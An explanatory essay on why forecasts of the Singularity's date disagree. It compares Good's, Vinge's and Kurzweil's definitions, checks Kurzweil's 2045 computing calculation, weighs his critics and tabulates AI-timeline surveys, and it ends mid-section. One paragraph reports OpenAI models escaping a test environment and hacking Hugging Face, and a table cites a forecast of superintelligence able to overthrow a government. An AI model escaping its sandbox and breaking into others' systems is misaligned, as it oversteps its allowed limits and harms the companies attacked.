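# Disagreement over the date of the Singularity, and forecasts that rest on one futurist's authority

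## What the Singularity is and how a date for it is stated

The technological Singularity is a hypothesised point at which machine intelligence drives change too fast for humans to predict or control. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea between the 1950s and the 1990s, and technologists have proposed dates for it ever since. Some think it has already begun, and others think it will never happen. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil's date, 2045, has dominated public discussion for two decades.

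People disagree about the date of the Singularity partly because they expect machines to improve at different speeds. But they also use the word for different events, and they often name a year without saying how sure they are of it. Either habit can make two forecasts look further apart, or closer together, than they are.

### Three versions and their tests

The statistician I. J. Good gave the oldest worked-out version of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity, so a program that beats everyone only at chess or at writing code does not qualify. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this runaway process an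 "intelligence explosion" and expected that ultraintelligent machines would one day design all later machines. The argument works only if improvements do not get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, centred his account of the Singularity on the limits of prediction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that technology would soon create greater-than-human intelligence, and that at this point "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection allows, while humans can simulate possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He reasoned that minds that ran such simulations even faster would stand to humans roughly as humans stand to animals, so humans could not expect to predict what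 those minds would do.

In Vinge's version, the Singularity has happened once an intellect above the human level exists and drives progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential, and without it he expected only "a glut of technical riches". He noted that John von Neumann had already spoken of a "singularity" in the 1950s, but thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind. Failed forecasts alone are weak evidence that the Singularity has happened, since people often mispredict technology.

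Kurzweil's version of the Singularity is about people as much as machines. He is an inventor and author who has worked in AI for 61 years, according to Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*. In an interview with Science Friday, he recalled predicting in 1999 that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test (conversing so well that a judge takes it for a person) and do basically anything a human can do. His 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, put the Singularity itself at 2045 by extrapolating the growth of computing power. The website for his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, still gives both dates.

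Kurzweil expects people to merge with intelligent machines in 2045. Smith, in a blog post for the Times of Israel, quotes his 2005 definition, on which this merger increases human intelligence "by a factor of trillions". That figure is hard to use as a test because it varies between accounts. The Cato Institute's reviewer of the sequel to Kurzweil's 2005 book describes people augmenting themselves with computing power millions of times beyond their biology. The two figures may measure different things, since one could refer to a whole civilisation and the other to a single person. When the host asked him for a definition in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil* episode, Kurzweil gave no figure and said the Singularity is where computers "really change our view of what's important and change who we are". Someone could reasonably argue that smartphones met that description years ago.

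These tests can give different answers about the same world. If a laboratory built Good's machine and kept it in a sealed basement, while nobody anywhere had a brain implant, the Singularity would have happened by Good's test but not by Kurzweil's. If instead implants made people far more intelligent and no machine thought for itself, the Singularity would not have happened by Good's test, because his machine would not exist. But Kurzweil could say that his merger had happened, and Vinge could agree that the Singularity had come, since he listed human–computer interfaces and biological enhancement among the routes to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2007 that the definitions conflict, because Kurzweil extends present trends past the arrival of superhuman intelligence, the point at which Vinge thought trends stop being a guide.

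### AGI, HLMI and superintelligence

Many so-called Singularity forecasts are about a different milestone, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or superintelligence. AGI is AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. HLMI, the term used in large surveys of AI researchers, is a harder standard that requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Because this standard includes manual work and cost, a system could count as AGI for years before anyone called it HLMI. Superintelligence means a system far above the best humans in practically all mental work, which is close to what Good called an ultraintelligent machine.

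All of these terms describe what machines can do, whereas the Singularity is an event in the world that those abilities might cause. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) write that humans may create human-level AI this century, and that an intelligence explosion may follow shortly afterwards. Because the second step is also uncertain, a person can expect AGI in 2030 and no Singularity ever, if they think improvement will then become slow and expensive. On Vinge's version, a Singularity could also happen without AGI, through networks or brain interfaces.

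Even people who expect both human-level machines and a Singularity disagree about how much time will separate them. Vinge thought the human era would end "shortly after" superhuman intelligence became possible. Kurzweil expects the Singularity sixteen years after machines reach human level.

People can agree on every event Kurzweil predicts and still date the Singularity differently. He expected non-biological computation to exceed the capacity of all living human brains by the early 2030s. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of his argument, he does not call that period the Singularity because the expansion of human intelligence is not yet profound enough. He places the Singularity in the mid-2040s, when the computing capacity produced each year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. A reader who accepts this whole schedule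 but defines the Singularity as the point when machines outgrow humanity would say "about 2032", while another who follows Kurzweil's definition would say "2045". A journalist could accurately report that they disagree by thirteen years, but no observation of computers would settle the disagreement, because they differ only over what the word means.

### What a stated year can mean

Vinge's abstract predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years". He acknowledged the writer Charles Platt's point that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like that for the previous thirty years. Such a forecast can never be proved wrong if the thirty years are always counted from the present, so Vinge gave fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He didn't attach a probability to "surprised", however. If he meant a 5%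 chance on each side of that range, he was 90% sure the event would fall within it. If he meant 20% on each side, he was only 60% sure, and a miss would count for much less against him.

In a passage that Vinge quotes, Good called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, meaning a probability above 50% by the end of 2000. No such machine appeared, but a forecast of, say, 55% would have allowed a 45% chance of that outcome.

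Forecasters today often give a **median date**, the year by which they think there is a 50% chance that the Singularity will have happened. Kurzweil gives a single year, 2045, with no range in the sentence where he sets it. A single year doesn't show how uncertain a forecaster is. The table shows three invented forecasters who would all answer "2045" if asked when to expect the Singularity, and the chance each assigns to its having happened by a given year.

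| | By 2035 | By 2045 | By 2055 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2% | 50% | 98% | over 99% |
| Ben | 30% | 50% | 65% | 85% |
| Carla | 1% | 30% | 59% | 60% |

Ana and Ben both have a median of 2045, but Ana's distribution is narrower. She gives only a 2% chance that the Singularity will not have happened by the end of 2055, so she would be badly wrong if it hadn't. Ben gives that outcome a 35% chance and would hardly be surprised by it. He also has far more reason than Ana to worry about the next few years. His most probable decade is the one ending in 2035, ten years before his median, because the rest of his probability is spread thinly across the century.

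Carla's answer is a **conditional forecast**. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the Singularity will happen, and that if it does, the timing will be as Ana expects. Her median date, given that it happens, is therefore 2045. Her overall median is later, around 2050, when Ana's probability reaches about 83% (60% of 83% is 50%). If Carla had put the chance of it ever happening at 40%, she would have no overall median, because her probability would never reach 50%. Anyone who gives "never" some probability has no average date at all, which is one good reason to use medians.

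Vinge's forecasts had conditions of this sort, which people who repeat the window tend to drop. In 1993 he allowed that "maybe it won't happen at all", because single neurons might compute far more than most researchers believed. The computers of the day could then be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and hardware progress would level off before closing the gap. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) kept the years 2005 to 2030 but called the Singularity the most likely "non-catastrophic outcome" for the relatively near future. He did not say how likely he thought catastrophe was, so the overall chance he gave the Singularity is unclear.

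A group's median date is the middle one of its members' answers. If five experts have personal medians of 2029, 2033, 2045, 2080 and never, the group's median is 2045, even though four of the five gave a different answer.

### Altman's claim that it has begun

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, placed the Singularity in the present in an interview that the podcast *Relentless* released on 25 July 2026. ABC News, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), quoted him as saying, "We're now, like, in the singularity." Küstür (2026), in *Sam Altman “Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz” dedi*, places the start of the exchange nearly seventeen minutes into the recording. Altman added that ten years earlier he and his colleagues had talked about this moment over lunch without taking it seriously.

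Altman uses "singularity" to mean a gradual process, not the crossing of a threshold. In The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, he describes AI as moving along an exponential curve with no single defining moment, and he had already written in 2025 that "the takeoff has started". This usage has good precedent in the notes for Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (September 2005), which describe a "soft takeoff" in which the transition takes years and people may argue over exactly when it began and ended.

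Still, the date depends mostly on which sense of "Singularity" is used. According to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, Altman suggested in 2025 that AI would surpass human intelligence in all areas by 2030. That expectation puts the Singularity around 2030 by Good's test or Vinge's, and it is consistent with Altman's view that the Singularity, in his own looser sense, is already here.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, complains in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that neither Altman nor Elon Musk, who had made the same announcement, has defined the term. He tries several definitions and finds none of them met, because people can still switch AI systems off and have not merged with them, and no machine does everything an expert can do. His objection to Good's version is the hardest to answer. His objection about control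 is weaker, since being able to switch a system off is only one part of controlling it.

Much of the argument depended on an incident disclosed days before the interview, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Srugim's *מאסק ואלטמן* quotes Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, who answer that a model which broke into systems during a test was exactly the same afterwards and had not learned or improved. That seems right, so the break-in is evidence about autonomy and poor security and has little bearing on an intelligence explosion.

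Van Rooyen (2026) put Altman's claim to two South African experts, Sidley and Rosman, in *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*. Both took the question to be whether AI is improving itself, but they reached different answers. They could disagree because this test does not specify how much human help is allowed. For example, Anthropic reported that its own models wrote 80% of its new code in May, according to the essay newsletter Telling the Future. Readers could disagree about whether that is self-improvement, because writing code is only part of designing a better model. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in remarks collected in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but notes that current systems cannot learn continually. He also compares the Singularity to a black hole's event horizon, which a traveller can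 cross without seeing anything change.

According to Vesti.bg, the evidence would be stronger if AI took over most of the research cycle while the human share kept falling, if gains carried over from one field to another, and if each generation helped to build a markedly stronger successor on a shortening schedule. People could measure all three. Altman runs a company that sells the systems he is judging, which gives others a reason to ask him for the measurements, though it does not make him wrong.

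## How Ray Kurzweil calculates 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil published the calculation behind 2045 in *The Singularity Is Near*, so readers can check it, whereas Altman offered no measurements for his claim that the Singularity has begun. Kurzweil multiplies the computing power that $1,000 buys by the amount the world spends on computing, and compares the result with the capacity of all human brains. His multiplication is correct, but the date depends heavily on how fast he expects growth to speed up and on a threshold he chose himself.

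### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns holds that technologies, especially computing, improve exponentially because each advance speeds the next, as when engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. A quantity that grows exponentially doubles at regular intervals, so it is about 1,000 times larger after ten doublings and a billion times larger after thirty. In *So what is the singularity?*, Kurzweil says that most long-range forecasts fall short because forecasters do not think in these terms.

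He also claims that the doublings are getting closer together. He plotted the computing power per dollar of 49 machines from across the twentieth century, and found that it took three years to double at the start of the century, two years in the middle and about one year by the time he wrote. In a 2001 essay, which The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes, he had concluded that the twenty-first century would bring as much progress as 20,000 years at the 2001 rate.

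The speed per dollar of Kurzweil's own computers took more than a year to double. In 1967 he used an IBM 7094 at MIT, and in 2004 he used a laptop that was 8,000 times faster and about 1,000 times cheaper. That eight-million-fold gain amounts to 23 doublings in 37 years, or one every 19 months. Kurzweil counts 24 doublings and gets 18.5 months. He correctly adds that including improvements in memory and software would shorten the doubling time, but he doesn't say by how much.

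Kurzweil accepts that no single technology improves forever. Each one follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all as it nears a limit. He claims that another technology takes over each time. Relays replaced electromechanical calculators, followed by vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end before 2020 and three-dimensional molecular computing to take over. The long-term trend therefore continues only if a replacement is ready each time.

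### From $1,000 of computing to 2045

Kurzweil measures computing in calculations per second (cps). He estimates the brain's capacity by working out what a computer would need to do the job of one small part, then scaling up. For example, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the image-processing layer of the retina detects edges and motion ten million times a second, and that a computer would need about 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion (10⁹) instructions per second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as this tissue, which gives roughly 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Similar estimates from hearing and from the cerebellum give 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵, and Kurzweil uses 10¹⁶ cps to be safe.

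| Quantity | Kurzweil's figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for $1,000 in 2005 | over 10⁹ cps | Measurement |
| Computing for $1,000 in the early 2030s | 10¹⁷ cps | Extrapolation |
| Computing for $1,000 in the mid-2040s | 10²⁶ cps | Extrapolation |
| One human brain | 10¹⁶ cps | Scaling up from small regions |
| All human brains | 10²⁶ cps | 10¹⁶ cps × 10¹⁰ people |
| World spending on computing in 2005 | over $10¹¹ a year | Estimate |
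| World spending on computing from 2030 | $10¹² a year | Assumption |
| Yearly output at the Singularity | 10⁹ times all human brains | Judgement |

A year's spending of a trillion dollars (10¹²) is a billion lots of $1,000, so in the early 2030s it would buy 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ cps, as much as all living human brains. Kurzweil does not think this is enough for a Singularity. By the mid-2040s the same money would buy 10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ cps, a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He therefore sets the date at 2045.

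The growth between those two steps would have to be much faster than Kurzweil's own estimates. A billionfold gain takes about 30 doublings. If "the early 2030s" means 2032, only 13 years remain until 2045, so computing per dollar would have to double every five months. Kurzweil reported a doubling time of about a year, and in an interview with ACM Ubiquity (2006) he allowed 25 years for a billionfold gain. The growth he implies before 2032 is also oddly slow. His chart has $1,000 buying 10¹⁶ cps in 2025, which leaves only a tenfold gain for the next seven years.

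Kurzweil's numbers are more consistent if the starting point is higher. He says that specialised chips and idle computers on the internet could raise the figure for the early 2030s to 10²⁰ cps per $1,000. The remaining gain is then a millionfold, or 20 doublings at about eight months each, which is close to the pace he assumes elsewhere. But the computers sold in 2032 would then already have a thousand times the computing power of all human brains combined, which makes it harder to see why the Singularity would come 13 years later.

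If the computing power that $1,000 buys doubled every year from 10⁹ calculations per second in 2005, it would reach 10²⁶ in about 2061. Kurzweil's date of 2045 is about 16 years earlier because he believes the rate of growth is also increasing.

AI Impacts, which reconstructed the argument step by step, points out that Kurzweil compares the brains alive at one time with the computers made in one year, when he should count all the computers in use. If output doubles every year, all the machines ever made add up to about twice the latest year's output, so the correction moves the date by a year at most. AI Impacts' more serious complaint is that Kurzweil does not explain why a multiple smaller than a billion would be insufficient, though the billionfold threshold might serve as an upper bound on when something disruptive should have happened.

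### What 2029 depends on

Kurzweil's 2029 forecast of human-level AI assumes much less hardware than his 2045 forecast of the Singularity. He expected $1,000 to buy one brain's worth of computing by around 2020, and supercomputers to reach that level early in the 2010s. A machine that passes a Turing test does not have to be cheap, so on his figures the hardware would be ready more than fifteen years before 2029.

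Kurzweil calls hardware "necessary but not sufficient", and the rest of his forecast is about software. He expected the software to come from reverse engineering the brain, which means scanning it, working out what each region does and writing programs that do the same. As evidence, he cited the yearly doubling of brain scanners' resolution, the similar growth of brain-scan databases, and the speed with which researchers turned such data into working models of individual regions. He concluded that the software would arrive about a decade after cheap hardware, and that computers would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. He also bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass by 2029.

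The weak point in Kurzweil's calculation is his choice of decade. If the resolution of brain scanners doubles every year from 2005, it improves about 17-million-fold by 2029, but nobody knows how much improvement is enough, or whether sharper pictures lead to understanding the brain at all. AI Impacts notes that Kurzweil argues software will develop fast without ever comparing its pace with that of hardware or measuring it in years.

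Kurzweil's stronger claim for 2029 is that a computer will do basically anything a human can, which requires much more than passing a conversation test. A complete working model of the brain might justify that claim. If a program without such a model fooled judges in conversation, it would pass the test but not establish the stronger claim.

### How far an error moves the date

If the Singularity needs *k* times as much computing as Kurzweil thought, and everything else stays the same, capacity has to double log₂(*k*) more times. If each doubling takes *T* years, the date moves later by *T* × log₂(*k*) years. For example, a requirement 1,000 times larger takes about 10 more doublings, which delays the date by about 10 years if computing doubles every year and 20 years if it doubles every two.

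| Computing needed, compared with Kurzweil's figure | Delay with one-year doubling | Delay with two-year doubling | Delay by Kurzweil's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 years | 7 years | none given |
| 1,000 times | 10 years | 20 years | 8 years |
| 1 million times | 20 years | 40 years | 15 years |
| 1 billion times | 30 years | 60 years | 21 years |

Kurzweil's delays are shorter because he expects the doubling time to keep shrinking. He uses them to argue that his prediction does not depend on a precise estimate of the brain's computing capacity. Within his model he is right, since exponential growth makes up for very large errors. He estimates that simulating every neuron in detail would take 10¹⁹ calculations per second, 1,000 times his working figure, which would delay the predicted date by only eight years.

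The same formula applies to the threshold. Someone who thought a yearly output of 1,000 times all human brains was disruptive enough to count as the Singularity would need a millionth of the computing that Kurzweil requires. If computing doubles every year, they would date the Singularity 20 years earlier than he does.

Only the past prices of computers are fully measured. The brain estimate starts from real data but assumes that the rest of the brain works about as efficiently as the retina. The future growth rate, the decade allowed for software and the billionfold threshold are judgements, and they largely determine the two dates. The formula also leaves out shortages of anything except computing, and Kurzweil's best-known critics concentrated on that omission.

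### Allen's objection about software

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves denied that software and brain science keep pace with hardware. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), they wrote that anything like Kurzweil's timeline would require "a massive acceleration" in the understanding of every part of the brain. They expected progress to slow instead, because the more researchers learn about the brain, the more complicated the next level of detail turns out to be. They called this the complexity brake. On this view, scanners can improve exponentially while understanding advances slowly.

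AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* presents the argument in terms of three routes to the software. Researchers could understand the brain in detail, copy it without fully understanding it, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely to succeed by 2045. They argued that discoveries about the brain come irregularly, and that even a perfect scan is of little use without knowing how the scanned parts behave. AI research seemed to them far from building an equivalent from scratch, and it did not seem to be improving exponentially.

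Kurzweil replied within days in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen appeared not to have read the book, since he cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the book's arguments. Its main argument on this point is that the genome contains a far simpler design for the brain than the brain's appearance suggests. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes of data, much of it repetition. Kurzweil estimates that it compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes, only part of which describes the brain. The basic wiring of the cerebellum, which contains more than half of the brain's neurons, appears in the genome once, and the growing brain repeats it billions of times with random variation.

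This answers the claim that complexity goes on without end, but it is less convincing as a reason to expect the software by 2029, because a short design can still be very hard to work out. The genome depends on the chemistry of living cells to take effect, so biologists who have sequenced all of it cannot simply run it like a program. By Kurzweil's own figures, an adult brain also holds about a billion times more information than the genome supplies for its design, and it gains the rest by growing and learning. AI Impacts judged Allen's case inconclusive too, because he gave no measured rates. Without them, his argument that progress is slow and much work remains cannot show that researchers will miss a particular year.

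### Data points, S-curves and mechanism

The physicist Theodore Modis objects to Kurzweil's choice of data points and to his treatment of S-curves. The choice of data matters most when Kurzweil applies his law to all of history, from the first steps of life, which took billions of years, to the emergence of the World Wide Web, which took only a few. Someone has to choose the milestones, and because people know recent events in more detail than ancient ones, the list tends to cluster near the present whether or not anything has sped up. Kurzweil can reply that he derives 2045 only from calculations per second per dollar, a well-defined index of computing. That seems a good reply, but it gives up much of the support that a general law was supposed to give the date.

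S-curves raise a harder problem because their early part looks just like an exponential. On the standard (logistic) S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling the technology has reached. At 1% of the ceiling, the technology still grows at 99% of its original rate, and at 10% it grows at 90%. Forecasters therefore can't tell from early data where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

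Bess, in *Appendix L*, takes Kurzweil's acceleration literally to show that it cannot last. If progress doubles in fourteen years from 2000, then in seven, then in three and a half, and so on, the intervals add up to 28 years, so infinitely many doublings would have to fit in before 2028. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, expects only finite growth and compares the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, where densities are finite but large enough to make it difficult to see past. His book puts the physical limit for a one-kilogram computer at 10⁴² cps or more. But a high limit shows only that physics permits the growth. Engineers still have to find each new technology in time, and four or five past shifts from one technology to the next are a small sample for concluding that they always will.

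How much weight those successions deserve is a historical question. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes over whether AGI will transform society are mostly historical too, since the two sides disagree more about how technology has changed in the past than about the machines.

The engineer Dan Luu, who reviewed well-known futurists' methods and graded their old predictions, accuses Kurzweil of fitting curves without asking what produces them. In one case, Luu says, Kurzweil plotted the shrinking of silicon transistors with a single much older point from before silicon. The old point bent the fitted curve upwards, and Kurzweil took the bend to mean that growth was itself accelerating. For decades, smaller transistors had used proportionally less power, so designers could run them faster without overheating the chip. But chip engineers already knew that this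 effect, called Dennard scaling, was about to end, and Luu recalls that even undergraduate courses covered it. In October 2005, a reader commenting on a review of Kurzweil's book made the same point, saying that chips had hit a "thermal brick wall" at about 4 GHz.

Luu finds the same habit outside computing. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually, and predicted that within a decade it would rise by more than a year annually. The actual gain was about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Most of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up, which is little evidence of how long the longest lives can become.

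Luu's point about mechanism applies to the chart behind 2045, but his point about a single early data point does not, because the chart includes machines from four technologies older than the integrated circuit. Kurzweil would answer that his measure is computation per dollar, which designers can raise in many ways besides faster transistors, and chip companies did turn to running many processors at once. Still, a forecaster who had studied heat and wiring in 2005 would have had good reason to expect slower growth, and Kurzweil's method had no way to take that reason into account.

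### Quiggin's objection about the economy

In *Singularity draft review (crossposted at CT)*, the economist John Quiggin (2005) argued that even if computing becomes as cheap as Kurzweil expects, the rest of life might not change much. He took Moore's law seriously but dismissed most of Kurzweil's claims about biotechnology and nanotechnology. He observed that progress outside computing had become very slow. Americans, for example, spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier, and in many cases travelled more slowly.

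For Quiggin, the answer depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, or how much more people buy when the price falls. If the price halves and people buy more than twice as much, the elasticity is above one, and computing takes up a growing share of the economy. Growth might then eventually approach the pace of Moore's law, as it did in communications, where Quiggin says technical progress jumped from 4 or 5% a year to 70% around 1990. If people buy less than twice as much, computing's share shrinks, it becomes nearly free, and everything else goes on as before. He thought the elasticity was slightly above one.

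Figures in Kurzweil's book allow a rough check of Quiggin's guess. The number of bits of memory shipped doubled every 1.1 years, while the cost per bit halved every 1.5 years. Taken at face value, these figures imply a price elasticity of demand of about 1.4 and revenue growth of 18% a year, the rate Kurzweil reports for the semiconductor industry. Rising incomes and new products also increased sales, so the true elasticity was probably lower, and Quiggin's guess looks about right.

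Quiggin also noted that in problems like weather forecasting, steady improvement takes exponentially more computation. If intelligence is like that, a billion times more computing would not make civilisation a billion times more intelligent, and Kurzweil's threshold would mean much less than it seems to. Quiggin was unconvinced that the Singularity was near, but he did not rule out that growth could accelerate greatly, and he thought even a small chance of this was worth planning for.

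In 2001, Kurzweil claimed that the American economy could safely grow faster than 3.5% a year. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the US think tank FAI, finds that between 2002 and 2024 the economy did so only in 2004, during a housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil acknowledges that productivity growth has slowed since the 1990s and calls it a puzzle. He argues that official statistics miss the value of free products. He estimates that Americans get over $1 trillion of benefit a year from social media, which adds only about $36 billion of advertising revenue to GDP. Some such benefit surely exists, but this defence makes his law of accelerating returns harder to test, because statistics can't distinguish unmeasured growth from no growth.

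### The assumptions in 2026

Computing has become much cheaper since 2005, but more slowly than Kurzweil projected. In the 2024 book he compares the IBM 7094, which cost $30 million in 2023 dollars, with a smartphone that costs a few hundred dollars and is hundreds of thousands of times more powerful. That implies computing per dollar doubled roughly every 20 to 22 months over 60 years. Phones are a poor test because their price also covers a screen and a camera, and graphics processors deliver more computing per dollar. Nvidia's RTX 5090 card, released in January 2025 at $1,999, performs about 10¹⁴ standard operations per second, or 5 × 10¹³ for $1,000. Kurzweil had projected 10¹⁶ by then, about 200 times more. By the formula above, his projection was seven or eight years too early if computing doubles every year, and about fifteen if it doubles every two. The gap is smaller for the less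 precise operations that AI programs often use, so its size depends on what counts as a calculation.

Molecular computing did not replace the integrated circuit. On an updated version of Kurzweil's chart, the seven most recent machines are all Nvidia graphics processors, which are silicon chips that do many calculations in parallel. The trend continued for a reason Kurzweil had not stressed, which supports his general optimism more than his account of how one technology replaces another.

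Developers built today's AI by training large neural networks, programs loosely inspired by neurons, on huge quantities of text and other data, not by scanning the brain and copying its regions, as Kurzweil's argument for 2029 assumed. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* recalls that researchers already had the idea of such networks in the 1960s but lacked the computing power to test it, and that Kurzweil never doubted computers would catch up, which they did. In his book, he also expected intelligent machines to learn for themselves instead of following millions of hand-written rules. Allen and Greaves were right that brain science would not supply the software on schedule, but they had also dismissed building it from scratch, the approach that produced today's systems. If a machine can do everything a human can by 2029, Kurzweil's date will have been correct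 even though most of his argument about the brain played no part in that result.

*The Singularity Is Nearer* keeps both 2029 and 2045 but makes a more modest claim about 2045. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that intelligence would expand a billionfold by that year, and in a 2024 interview he said a millionfold. If both figures measure the same thing, the Singularity would require a thousandth of the computing it did before. With the growth he originally projected, it should come eight to ten years sooner, in the second half of the 2030s. To keep 2045, he would have to assume slower growth or stop deriving the date from the calculation.

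## Where current forecasts fall

When AI Impacts first surveyed AI researchers in 2016, their combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that outdo human workers at every task, was 2061. That was 32 years later than Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI. The researchers' forecast has since moved to 2042, and most other current forecasts give some form of human-level AI an even chance of arriving between about 2028 and 2050. Kurzweil's date is now near the early end of that range. His date for the Singularity, 2045, is harder to compare with other forecasts because few surveys cover the Singularity itself.

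AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the main results. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters (people identified through forecasting tournaments as unusually accurate). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's latest dates for AGI. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026).

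Individuals have given dates too. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, revises its members' medians every few months. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) gives the spring medians. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), and interviewed Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, in *Paul Christiano* (2026). The essayist Scott Alexander lists his probabilities in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeats a range for company leaders from the institute's first report, and OpenAI set itself a target in *Research acceleration* (September 2026).

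| Who was asked | How many | When | Event dated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 1,580 | December 2024 | HLMI | 50% by 2042 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Same survey | December 2024 | Machines able to do every occupation | 50% by 2098 |
| Experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | At least 264, including superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
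| Superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | Included above | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| AI researchers (Cybernews) | 103 | October 2026 | AGI | 22% say it exists, 24% within two years, 4% never |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | One person | Spring 2026 | AI that replaces human programmers | Median mid-2028 |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | One person | Spring 2026 | AI that replaces human programmers | Median mid-2030 |
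| Daniel Kokotajlo | One person | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Ege Erdil | One person | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion within three years | 10–20% |
| Ege Erdil | One person | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Paul Christiano | One person | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year, if nobody slows down |
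| Scott Alexander | One person | Undated | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Not stated | By late 2025 | Human-level AI | 2026–2029 |
| OpenAI | One company | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |

### AI Impacts' survey of researchers

For its latest survey round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a higher response rate for the first round, in 2016, when 352 of the 1,634 authors contacted replied, or 21%.

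A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't, and there are reasons to suspect bias in both directions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field, which would make the date too early. But AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it draws on. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at the companies. If that holds generally, having too few company researchers would make the date too late, but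 nobody has measured which bias is larger.

The combined date of 2042 is probably the year in which the researchers' average probability reached 50%, rather than the middle answer. The team behind the 2016 survey calculated its date this way, by averaging the probabilities that the researchers' answers gave for each year, and the later surveys used very similar methods, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

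The invented forecasters Ana, Ben and Carla show how the two methods can differ. Their probabilities for 2045 are 50%, 50% and 30%, which average 43%, and their average for 2055 is 74%. The average reaches 50% in about 2047, but the middle of their three medians is 2045. People who give a high chance of "never" or "very late" can make the averaged date later without changing the middle answer.

An average can also hide how uncertain and divided the researchers are. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers together gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, about four years away, and a 50% chance by 2047, 24 years away. AI Impacts noted that individual answers differed a lot around these averages.

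The researchers' forecast for all occupations is much later than their forecast for HLMI, by 56 years in the latest round. AI Impacts says the reason for such a large gap is unclear, though differences in definition and wording may explain part of it.

### How the researchers' date has moved

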